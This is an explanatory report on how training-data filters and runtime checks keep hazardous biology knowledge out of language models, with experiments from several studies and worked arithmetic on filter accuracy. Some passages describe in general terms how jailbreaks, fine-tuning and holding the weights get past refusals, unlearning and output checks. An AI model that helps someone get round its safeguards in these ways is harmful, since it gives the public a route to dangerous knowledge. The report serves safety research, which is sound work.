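# Filtering training data compared with safety checks at run time: what each can keep out of an AI model

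## Two places to stop harm: the training data and the running model

A large language model is a computer program that generates text using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of existing text. Some of that text could help a reader do serious damage, for instance by making a virus spread more easily between people. A developer who wants to keep the model from giving such help can choose which documents it is trained on, and can also check what people ask the finished model and what it answers.

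A check that decides what a model may learn from is a training-time gate. Its main form is the training-data filter, which removes documents from the collection before training starts. A check on the requests, outputs or internal activity of a finished model is a runtime gate. (Some papers say inference-time gate, because inference is the field's word for running a trained model.)

Rathi and Radford (2026) report in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that most leading laboratories do some basic filtering, but what they filter can vary widely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a filter that removed duplicates, sexual content and personal details, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for later. Removing the biology a weapon maker would need would take much more targeted filtering.

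### From document to answer

A model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make the token that actually follows a little more probable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science for policymakers, puts the scale at billions or trillions of examples, and weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A fact is "in" the weights, without anyone having entered it, to the extent that they make its correct wording a likely continuation.

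Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tested how models learn individual facts. They inserted invented passages, such as an account of the fortieth government of Mars, into the training data of partly trained copies of an open model. After each training step, they measured the probability the model gave to the key phrase. This probability jumped when the model trained on the passage, then fell as training moved on to other text. Training on the passage ten times, 100 steps apart, produced a larger gain than training on it once. So a model tends to retain a fact that appears in hundreds of documents and lose one that appears only once. The version with 7 billion weights also gained more from each exposure than the version with 1 billion, so the few documents a filter misses may have more effect on a larger model.

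A freshly pretrained model only continues text. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant by training it further on sample conversations, then rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Post-training is a form of fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on a smaller dataset. It includes refusal training, in which the model learns to decline harmful requests. According to Rathi and Radford, pretraining gives the model capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and post-training draws them out in a usable form. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes fine-tuning for safety as often a "wrapper" over what the model can already do, so that the model keeps the knowledge but stops showing it.

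When someone sends a request to a commercial service, the message may first go through an input check, a separate program that looks for signs of misuse. The model then produces its reply token by token, perhaps after writing out intermediate reasoning or searching the web. An output check may inspect the reply before the user sees it. None of these steps changes the model's weights.

### Who can undo what

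How long each of these safeguards lasts depends largely on who holds the weights. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own machines, and users reach the model through an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Some hosted services fall in between because they let customers fine-tune the model. Bengio and colleagues stress that releasing weights is irreversible, because a hosting site can take down its own copy but can't delete the copies people have already saved. Theft could also leave a hosted model close to an open one, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025.

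With a training-data filter, the developer settles which documents to remove before pretraining begins. Typically a classifier scores each document for how likely it is to be hazardous, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter catches. Precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. Suppose a collection of a million documents contains 1,000 hazardous ones, and the filter removes 3,000 documents, 900 of them hazardous. Recall is 90% and precision is 30%, because the filter has missed 100 hazardous documents and removed 2,100 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the hazardous documents but also remove more harmless ones. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) deliberately accepted this trade-off in *Deep Ignorance*, where their stricter filter removed 8.42% of pretraining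 documents. After training, the model contains no filter for an attacker to switch off, so the attacker has to supply the missing information.

Refusal training changes the model's weights, and the developer's decisions about what the model should refuse stay fixed from the end of post-training until the next update. A user can try to get around the training with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make the model comply anyway. Anyone who can fine-tune the model can train the refusals away.

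Unlearning also acts on the weights, but it targets the knowledge itself. The developer alters a trained model so that it no longer shows what it learned about some subject. The subject to remove is the forget domain, and everything the developer wants left intact is the retain domain. To test whether biology knowledge has gone, researchers mostly use WMDP-Bio, the biology part of a public multiple-choice test that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published for this purpose in *The WMDP Benchmark*. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. A public exam on real weapon-making would itself be a hazard, so the questions cover knowledge that is closely related to the dangerous material or leads up to it. Li and colleagues give 4,157 questions for the whole test, which also covers chemistry and cybersecurity; *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives 3,668 for the public release. The biology part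 has about 1,200.

Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so a score above 25% may not reflect knowledge. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

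The unlearning method that Li and colleagues released with the test, called CUT, shows how the technique works. It fine-tunes the model to minimise a sum of two penalties:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

Both penalties concern the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. The forget term is small when the activations on hazardous text resemble those of the original model pushed towards "novice" and away from "expert". The retain term is small when the activations on ordinary text stay close to the original model's. The constant α sets how much the retain term counts. On a model with 7 billion weights, CUT reduced accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 65.5% to 29.3%. Average accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but accuracy on introductory virology fell much more.

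Li and colleagues also attacked the unlearned models with automatically generated prompts and could not recover the knowledge. But prompt attacks don't change the model's weights, and unlearning has held up poorly against attackers who can change them. Rathi and Radford conclude from the later literature that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) likewise treat unlearning after pretraining as something an attacker can rapidly undo.

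Input and output checks run separately on each exchange, and the provider can change the rules whenever a new trick appears. Like training-data filters, they have thresholds, recall and precision, but these apply to requests or answers instead of documents. Users of the hosted service can try to evade the checks but cannot remove them, though the checks are absent when someone runs downloaded weights.

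### Facts, capabilities and propensities

A developer may want to keep facts, capabilities or propensities out of a model. A fact might be which mutation has a certain effect. A capability is something the model can do when someone makes it try, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed. A propensity is something the model tends to do without being pushed, such as going along with harmful requests or insulting people. Deleting documents from the training data does not affect all three equally.

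Filtering training data works best on precise facts. If a detail appears only in a small set of papers, removing those papers removes the detail from the training data.

A capability is harder to trace to particular documents because it combines facts with general reading and reasoning skills that the model learns from harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models biology questions together with a paper abstract that contained the answer, and the models did nearly as well as an unfiltered one. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to use them. Models can also learn capabilities from small fragments of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English web pages, picked up some basic French from occasional French phrases quoted in English documents. A filter that judges whole documents will either miss such fragments or remove a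 lot of good text to catch them.

The evidence on filtering out propensities is less favourable. Two other groups removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that a model can learn rudeness or compliance from almost any text, because neither requires precise knowledge, and that a model that has seen little bad behaviour may be worse at recognising it. Their hypothesis rests on comparing studies that used different models and filters. Bengio and colleagues read the wider literature similarly, concluding that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

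### One hazardous document

A technical paper might contain one detail that a weapon maker would need and that textbooks leave out. Three people try to get this detail from an AI model. The first is an ordinary user who asks for it in plain words. The second is a determined user of the hosted service who disguises the request in many different ways. The third has a copy of the model's weights.

Suppose first that the filter catches the paper and every other text with the same detail. The ordinary user gets a refusal or a wrong guess. The determined user may get past the model's refusals, but as the blog version of EleutherAI's study *Deep Ignorance* argues, even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to help if it is ignorant of the subject. That user can still paste the paper in or have the model find it online. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone with such a search tool could use it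 without the model. That is mostly right, though a model that explains a difficult paper to a novice still adds something. The holder of the weights has to collect relevant text and train the model on it. After 300 million tokens of such training, the filtered models in the study still scored below the unfiltered one.

Suppose the filter misses the paper and no later safeguard covers the subject. If the paper was the only source of the hazardous detail, the experiments of Chang and colleagues suggest that the detail will have largely faded by the end of training. The ordinary user will probably get a vague answer. The determined user, who asks many times, may get the right answer mixed in with wrong ones and be unable to tell which is right. The holder of the weights can fine-tune the model on related material and hope to strengthen what remains of the detail. But hazardous details usually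 appear in more than one document. If 200 documents contain this one and the filter has a recall of 95%, about ten get through, and a detail that appears ten times in training is more likely to persist than one that appears once. For all three people, the outcome then moves closer to that of a model trained without a filter.

If the model has learned the detail thoroughly and refusal training covers it, the model refuses the ordinary user. A determined user needs a working jailbreak, and these are not rare. Bengio and colleagues cite a project that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Someone who holds the weights can get the detail with little effort, because unsafe knowledge remains in the weights after refusal training, as O'Brien notes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*. This attacker may not need hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues tried a sturdier kind of post-training,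 which scrambles the model's internal activity on dangerous subjects, and it quickly stopped working after they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

In the last case, the model has learned the detail and would give it, but an output check screens its replies. The ordinary user sees a blocked reply. The determined user has to get the answer in a form the check doesn't recognise, and each failed attempt gives the provider a chance to notice and close the account. The holder of the weights can run the model without the check and read the answer.

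| | Training-data filter | Runtime gate |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Documents, and through them the weights | One request, one answer, or the model's activity while producing it |
| Timing | Decides once, before pretraining | Decides again at every use |
| Reversibility | Hard to reverse: the developer must train again to restore lost text or to remove what slipped in | Easy to reverse: the provider can change the rules at any time |
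| Cost of an error | A miss can stay in the weights for the life of the model; a wrong removal takes knowledge from every user | A miss lets one answer out, and repeats until the provider fixes it; a wrong block costs one user one answer |
| Dependence on control of the weights | Still has an effect after release or theft, until someone trains the knowledge in | Works only while the provider controls the weights |

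## Building a filter for training data

To build a training-data filter, a developer defines the forget domain, collects labelled examples of it, chooses a classifier and sets the threshold. The developer then runs the classifier over the corpus (the full collection of training text), replaces the removed text and inspects what is left. Mistakes in the definition or the labels affect every later step.

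### Defining and labelling the forget domain

Some data are already labelled by category, so developers can exclude whole categories. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples from biology. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, exclude viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus). Those for ESM3-open, a protein model, exclude a large set of viral proteins. Web text has no such labels, so the developer has to define what to exclude and train a classifier to identify it.

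Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping biology, which required an especially fine distinction. Their definition of medicine includes symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology, but excludes psychiatry, public health, pregnancy and childcare. They based it mostly on the topics of the medical exams they later used to test their models. O'Brien and colleagues started from a collection of papers that was released with the WMDP test and includes the papers behind its questions. In both cases the filter and the test share a definition, so the filter will probably look better on the test than it would on hazards the test writers didn't think of.

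Whoever defines what a filter removes also decides what users can learn from the model. *Position* (2026) argues that filtering tools can also be used for censorship. Keyword lists can easily remove specific facts or historical events, and filters built on language models can remove more abstract things such as viewpoints.

The next step is to find examples. O'Brien and colleagues had 24,453 papers on hazardous biology and 66,360 on general biology. A classifier trained only on scientific papers may fail on a lecture or a news story with the same content, so they had a language model rewrite each hazardous paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article. They also added about 75,000 web documents, which a larger language model had labelled.

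A developer can also start with very few labels. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains how the company kept violent and sexual pictures out of the training data for DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator. OpenAI began with a few hundred positive and negative examples per category to train a classifier. To find harmless pictures that the classifier wrongly flagged, OpenAI lowered the threshold until the classifier caught nearly everything harmful, then had people label what it flagged. To find harmful pictures that the classifier missed, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of it on different parts of the labelled data and noted which harmful examples they tended to miss. It then searched the unlabelled collection for similar pictures and had people label those too.

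### Keywords first, then a small classifier

O'Brien and colleagues apply a check that takes very little compute to every document, and one that takes more to the few that fail it. To build the term list for the first check, they used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, to extract scientific terms from 15,231 of the hazardous papers and then to confirm that each term was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if hazardous papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences. The final list has 6,178 terms, many of which are names of viruses, though some are as general as "bioinformatics".

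A text search then looks for these terms in every document. Of the 410 million documents in the main pretraining corpus, 91.58% had fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data. The other 8.42% went to the second stage, a version of ModernBERT-Large that O'Brien and colleagues had fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. ModernBERT-Large is a small language model suited to classifying text. The fine-tuned model scores a long document in chunks, and the filter removes the document if any chunk scores above the threshold.

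The threshold greatly affects how much the filter removes. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on the main corpus and then on a smaller, higher-quality collection with more science in it, a stage called annealing. With a threshold of 0.5, the two-stage filter removed 2.02% of the annealing documents. They chose 0.0105 instead, so that even slight suspicion was enough to remove a document, and the filter removed 4.96%. Their strictest filter has no classifier and removes everything the keyword search escalates, including 9.36% of the annealing documents.

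Removing so many biology papers also lowers the share of science in the training data, so O'Brien and colleagues filled the gaps in the annealing collection with documents that the keyword search had escalated and the classifier had cleared. They also repeated a small part of the data so that every model trained on the same 550 billion tokens. Otherwise, a filtered model might do worse because it had trained on less text.

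Running both the keyword search and the classifier on all the data added 0.83% to the computing needed to train the model. About half of that went on generating synthetic training examples for the classifier, and less than a third on running the classifier over the corpus. Using only the keyword search in the main stage of training, and both filters in annealing, added 0.61%. The percentage may well be lower for larger models, because they need more computing per document to train, but the computing needed to filter each document doesn't have to increase.

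A developer could save more by filtering only the last part of the data, but the savings don't seem worth the loss in effectiveness. When Rathi and Radford started filtering 40% of the way through training, their filter was about ten times less effective.

A filter's effect on hundreds of millions of documents is difficult to check. On a labelled test set, the keyword search caught 98% of hazardous documents. Its precision was 58% when the set came only from the WMDP collections, and 44% when it included web documents. O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure precision or recall on the training corpus itself, because they would have had to label too much of it. They inferred that recall was high from how poorly the trained models did on hazardous questions.

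O'Brien and colleagues read random samples of what the two-stage filter had removed. These included a report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. They also included a set of French translation exercises, one of which mentioned drought monitoring. The researchers suspect that translation exercises confuse the classifier because it was trained only on English text. They conclude that the filter probably has a high rate of false positives, meaning harmless documents that it removes.

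### The arithmetic of a second stage

Because harmful documents are rare, a filter with a low error rate can still remove mostly harmless text. For example, if 0.1% of the documents in a corpus of one billion are harmful, there are one million harmful documents. A filter with 95% recall catches 950,000 of these and misses 50,000. If it also flags 1% of the harmless documents, it removes about 10 million of them, so fewer than one in ten of the removed documents are harmful.

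The developer could add a second classifier that checks only the documents the first one flagged, again with 95% recall but with a false positive rate of 5%. It confirms 902,500 of the 950,000 harmful documents and returns the other 47,500 to the corpus, along with all but about half a million of the harmless ones. The loss of harmless text falls by 95%, but the number of harmful documents in the training data nearly doubles, to 97,500. Lowering the second classifier's threshold might raise its recall to 99% and its false positive rate to 20%, which gives a result between this one and that of the first classifier alone.

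| Invented corpus of one billion documents | Harmful documents missed | Harmless documents removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 50,000 | 9,990,000 | 9% |
| Second stage with 95% recall, 5% false positives | 97,500 | 499,500 | 64% |
| Second stage with 99% recall, 20% false positives | 59,500 | 1,998,000 | 32% |

These figures are optimistic because they assume the second classifier is as accurate on flagged documents as on any others, but flagged documents are the ones that look hazardous. A harmless virology paper flagged by a keyword search will probably also get a high score from the classifier.

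The low threshold that O'Brien and colleagues chose resembles the bottom row. OpenAI made a similar choice for DALL·E 2, explaining that wrongly removing data is easier to correct than leaving unwanted data in, because teaching a model something new later is much easier than making it forget.

### Why the best test score produced a bad filter

The arithmetic assumes the second stage's recall is known, but a developer has to estimate it from test documents, and the estimate can be badly wrong. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and compared six ways to detect it.

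| Classifier | What makes it flag a document | What it runs on |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | The text resembles examples labelled harmful | A small language model |
| Prompted | The text breaks written rules given in the prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model |
| Holdout loss, fine-tuned | A model trained further on harmful text predicts the document much better than the original model does | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
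| Holdout loss, prompted | The same comparison, using a model with harmful examples in its prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| FastText | The text contains words and word pairs typical of harmful text | A far cheaper statistical model |
| Named entities | The text has a high density of names from a list | Text search, the cheapest of all |

They had no labelled documents to test these on, so they generated some. For harmless documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. For harmful ones, a version of the same model that doesn't refuse requests answered questions from WMDP. Chen and colleagues then gave every classifier except the list of names an F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R into one number:

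F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect classifier scores 1, and the score falls sharply if either precision or recall is low. The prompted classifier scored highest at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned one at 0.94.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues ran the small fine-tuned classifier over everything and tried two additions: flagging documents with the list of names as well, and using the prompted classifier as a second step. They trained models from scratch on each version of the data, at several thresholds, and compared them with models trained on unfiltered data. The list of names made no consistent difference. With the prompted classifier as the second step, the filter failed completely, and the models did slightly better on weapons questions than those trained on unfiltered data.

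Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. Real training documents may differ too much from the synthetic ones, and harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt, so a classifier does better by learning from labelled examples. The first explanation seems likely because every document in their test was a Claude answer to an exam question. A classifier can be very good at telling two kinds of exam answer apart without recognising a hazardous passage in an old forum thread. The precision of O'Brien and colleagues' keyword search also fell once the test included web documents.

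Chen and colleagues also read samples of flagged documents, which did contain the kind of information they wanted to remove. Reading flagged documents helps check a filter's precision, but it can't show what the filter has missed. To find that out, a developer has to label documents that the filter passed, or train a model on the filtered data and test it.

Chen and colleagues ultimately used the fine-tuned classifier alone, with a threshold of 0.939. They chose that threshold using the trained models' results, as a point where scores on weapons questions fell and scores on other subjects did not fall significantly. It isn't comparable with the 0.0105 that O'Brien and colleagues used, because the two classifiers' scores have no common scale.

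### Filtering single tokens

Both of these filters keep or remove whole documents. Rathi and Radford found that only about 23% of documents in a corpus of educational web pages had no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

The alternative is to filter within documents. The filter in the *Beam Model Technical Report* does something similar for personal details, but many of these, such as phone numbers, have a recognisable form. Medical knowledge doesn't, and nobody has a large collection of text with every medical token marked.

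Rathi and Radford got their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a language model's activations as a small number of active features, chosen from a list of thousands. Many of these features respond to one recognisable subject, such as pharmaceutical research. Rathi and Radford used an existing autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, and had Claude models describe each feature and decide whether it was medical. After they discarded features with unreliable descriptions, about 600 were left.

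They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were four standard deviations above their average activity on it. They then labelled each neighbour of a medical token as medical too if at least one of the features was active on it at all, and repeated this until no more labels changed. The second rule is needed because ordinary words can be part of a medical instruction, like "insert the" in "insert the catheter".

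Running a model with 9 billion weights over an entire pretraining corpus would take far too much compute, so Rathi and Radford labelled only a sample this way. They then trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million tokens from that sample.

The small classifier needs the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" could belong to medicine or to computer security. It is a simple linear classifier fitted to the combined activations of two small language models, one trained to predict text from left to right and the other from right to left. A pair with 122 million weights in total reached an F1 score of 0.880 on web text, compared with 0.812 for the same kind of classifier on ModernBERT-Large, which has 395 million. Larger models trained partly on medical papers raised the score to 0.894.

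Once the classifier has marked the tokens, there are two ways to keep the model from learning them. In loss masking, the training program leaves the marked tokens out of the loss, the penalty that training reduces:

L = −Σ mₜ · log p(xₜ | earlier tokens)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the actual token xₜ, and mₜ is 0 for a marked token and 1 for any other. The model still receives the marked tokens as input when it predicts the words that follow, but training doesn't reward it for producing the marked tokens. In token removal, the program also replaces each marked token with a placeholder, so the model never receives it as input.

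Loss masking leaves sentences readable, but the model may learn something about the marked words from the words around them. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, removal suppressed medical knowledge more strongly than loss masking did.

One experiment compared token and document filtering by training models with 521 million weights on data filtered by one method or the other, with between 3% and 50% of all tokens removed. When two models were equally bad at predicting medical text, the one trained on token-filtered data was better at predicting biology text. This is good evidence that token filtering is more precise, at least for a subject with a distinctive vocabulary and at this small scale.

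Topic is only a proxy for what a developer wants to remove, which is any text that makes the model more dangerous, whether or not it mentions the subject. *Bergson* (2026), which introduces software for tracing a model's abilities to its training data, describes an attempt to measure a text's effect on the model directly. The software's developers fine-tuned a strictly filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues on 130 million tokens, most of them from the WMDP papers, and estimated how much each token affected performance on WMDP-Bio. Filtering tokens by these estimates raised the model's loss on WMDP-Bio by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random filtering. The experiment did not include a topic classifier, so it isn't clear which method would do better. Estimating each token's effect also requires training a model on the hazardous text first.

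### How much mislabelling matters

No classifier gets every label right. Rathi and Radford's best one still disagrees with the autoencoder labels on 11% of tokens. To find out how much such errors matter, they added more on purpose. They flipped a random share r of the classifier's decisions and trained models on the results. If a is the classifier's accuracy before flipping, the new error rate is

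1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

because a decision ends up correct if it was right and stayed the same, or was wrong and got flipped. With an accuracy of 89%, flipping one decision in ten raises the error rate from 11% to 18.8%.

The filter's effect was measured as a compute slowdown, which is how many times less training an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model on medical text. A better filter gives a larger slowdown. A small increase in errors made a good filter much less effective, but further errors mattered less and less as the filter got worse. So improving a filter that is already good is worth more than it might seem.

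A filter's errors can do more harm when they are systematic than when they are random. A filter that misses a random tenth of hazardous passages still removes most mentions of every fact. A real classifier tends to make the same mistake on the same kind of text, so it may remove every mention of one fact but miss every mention of another, perhaps because the second appears mainly in a language the classifier never trained on.

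A developer who can't improve the classifier can lower its threshold. Suppose a weak classifier with a very low threshold removes 99% of medical text and 60% of everything else (invented figures). A large model with enough training may still learn what it needs from the 40% of other text that remains. When Rathi and Radford removed larger and larger shares of tokens, the stricter filters gave a better balance between losing medicine and keeping other subjects in large enough models, but they also made the models worse in all subjects.

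Rathi and Radford conclude that even a bad classifier can make a good filter, but this experiment supports that only indirectly, because it used their best classifier at different thresholds. A lower threshold catches hazardous text with middling scores, but not hazardous text that the classifier scores as completely harmless. Using one also requires plenty of spare text and computing, which a developer short of good data may not have.

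There is more direct evidence that token classifiers can learn from rough labels. Many subjects may have no autoencoder with suitable features, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or documents and gave every token the label of the text around it. Classifiers trained on these labels were only slightly worse. The researchers also trained larger classifiers on labels from a very small model. The larger token classifier was better than the small model that had labelled its data, but the larger document classifier was worse. Developers can also deal with poor labels by designing the model so that sensitive knowledge collects in a part they can remove.

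### What a filter does to the remaining data

Bengio and colleagues list damage to dataset quality among the main difficulties of filtering. Some of this damage comes from a filter's mistakes, which are rarely spread evenly across topics. The filter that removed reports on oil prices and basketball left less virology in the training data, but also less everyday writing about the Covid pandemic.

To test the filters for DALL·E 2, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier image generator, GLIDE, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered dataset. The filtered model produced fewer violent and sexual pictures, as intended. But when OpenAI asked for pictures of "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men.

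Every training picture came with a caption, so OpenAI could count how often certain words appeared before and after filtering. The filters reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, and that the classifiers may also have been biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, written for the next version of the product, gives much the same explanation.

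OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. In its example, a dataset has equal numbers of cat and dog pictures. If a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs, twice as many cats as dogs remain. Counting each remaining dog picture twice restores the balance.

To do this without choosing the categories by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. The weight of a picture x is then

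w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

A picture with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier that estimates this chance simple, so that it would pick up only the broad kinds of picture that had become rarer. A more powerful classifier might have learned the exact rule that the filters applied. After reweighting, the frequencies of the words "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original values, though OpenAI cautioned that word counts are only a rough measure of bias.

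The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures didn't break OpenAI's rules. Reweighting can compensate for this loss only where similar pictures remain, because it works by giving those pictures more weight in training.

The same correction could backfire for a filter on hazardous biology. It gives the largest weights to items that most resemble what the filter removed, including the hazardous papers it missed, so training would count those papers several times. The replacement documents that O'Brien and colleagues used carry a similar risk. They come from the documents that the keyword search flagged, so they could include hazardous papers that the classifier wrongly cleared.

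## Measuring what the trained model does not know

The most direct way to measure a filter's effect is to train two models in the same way, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and give both the same tests. A good filter produces a large gap between their scores on the forget domain and almost none on the retain domain. Without the unfiltered model, a low score on hazardous questions could mean that the model is too small to know much about anything.

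Chen and colleagues drew their filtered dataset from a larger pool of documents so that it had as many examples as the unfiltered one, which kept the amount of training equal. Each new version of the data requires another complete training run, which keeps these experiments small. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights under a computing contract worth $476,000.

### Guessing answers without the question

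O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it reached about 50% on WMDP-Bio, and used the rest of their compute on filtered versions. On the full public test, the unfiltered model scored 52.8% and the model with the strictest filter scored 39.9%. But always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so neither score is strong evidence of how much the models know.

To measure how often models could guess correctly, O'Brien and colleagues showed three larger open-weight models only the four answer options for each question. The models picked the right answer 50% to 55% of the time. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. In one of these, about what an enzyme does in influenza viruses, the correct option is the longest and most detailed. The researchers removed all 405 and called the remaining 868 questions the robust set.

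They also built a cloze set, in which the model sees the question but not the options. The test program takes each of the four answers in turn and works out how probable the model finds it as a continuation of the question:

score(answer) = (1/n) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | question, earlier tokens of the answer)

Dividing by n, the number of tokens in the answer, keeps short answers from scoring higher just because they are short. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. This format doesn't work for questions with options like "Both A and C", so the researchers dropped 197 questions and kept 1,076.

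| Filter in the main stage / in annealing | Robust multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keywords / keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keywords / keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Keywords and classifier / the same | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Keywords and classifier / keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% |

On the cloze questions, every filtered model does about as well as random guessing. A random guesser's score on 1,076 questions would typically differ from 25% by about 1.3 points, so none of the four results is clearly different from chance. On the robust multiple-choice questions, the filtered models still score 9 to 12 points above chance. The differences between the four filters are too small on either test to say which removed the most knowledge.

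Some of those 9 to 12 points are probably guesswork too. The robust set leaves out only the questions that all three models guessed correctly. Their overall scores imply that the three models would still get between 27% and 34% of the robust set right without seeing the questions. The filtered models may be worse at guessing, since they are much smaller, but a score of 35% on this set is weak evidence that the filtered models know any hazardous biology.

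Guessing and knowledge are also hard to separate completely. On the 405 questions that the researchers removed, the strictest filter lowered the score from 73% to 49%, a bigger drop than on the robust set. Apparently, a model needs some familiarity with biology to pick the most plausible of four options, even when it can do so without seeing the question.

The low scores could also have arisen because the filter removed exam-style documents, leaving the model unfamiliar with multiple-choice tests. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning filtered and unfiltered models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents with the hazardous biology taken out. Both gained about two points on the robust set, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points, so the filtered model very likely scored lower because it did not know the material.

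### How a drop of 2.9 points becomes 33%

Chen and colleagues report that their chosen filter reduced performance on weapons questions from WMDP by 33%. The accuracy itself fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points. To get 33%, they counted only the part of each score above the 25% that guessing gives:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model's lead over guessing was one third smaller than the unfiltered model's. Subtracting the score expected from guessing is sensible, but the lead was so small that minor errors in the scores change the result a lot. If both scores were off by 0.4 points in opposite directions, the reduction could be as low as 25% or as high as 41%. The one-third figure probably also overstates the reduction a little, because the same results guided the choice of threshold.

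The more serious limitation is that the unfiltered model knew so little. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest from four options. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/4, which gives a k of about 12% for the unfiltered model and 8% for the filtered one, a difference of about four answers in a hundred. The model that Li and colleagues used for their unlearning experiments scored 65.5% on the biology questions, so it knew far more, and we can't tell from Chen and colleagues' result how much of that knowledge a filter would remove.

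The same formula gives very different results for O'Brien and colleagues' models depending on the test. Their filters removed 35% to 50% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing on robust multiple choice questions, and 84% to 100% of it on cloze questions. A percentage reduction therefore means little without the question format and the unfiltered model's score.

### Compute slowdown

Exam scores stop being informative once a model is only guessing. Loss on text about the subject still rises as the model gets worse at predicting that text, but it is hard to tell whether a difference of 0.3 in loss is large or small. The compute slowdown converts this difference into an amount of training, which is easier to interpret.

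To calculate it, researchers first train a series of unfiltered models of increasing size and plot each one's loss on the forget domain against the computing used to train it. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall roughly on a straight line, which means that loss follows a power law:

L = a · C^(−α)

Here C is the training compute, and a and α are constants fitted to the points. The researchers then use the unfiltered line to find how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss as a filtered model. The slowdown is the filtered model's compute divided by that amount.

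For example, suppose an unfiltered model's loss on medical text is 4.0 after one unit of computing and falls by a tenth with every tenfold increase in computing (invented figures). The loss is 3.6 after 10 units, 3.24 after 100 and 2.92 after 1,000. If a filtered model's loss is still 3.6 after 1,000 units, the unfiltered model reached the same loss with 10, so the slowdown is 100-fold.

Rathi and Radford measured this in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They used medical research articles for the forget domain, and articles on biology and unrelated subjects for the retain domain. For the largest models, filtering whole documents caused a slowdown of about 30-fold, and removing individual tokens caused one of over 7,000-fold.

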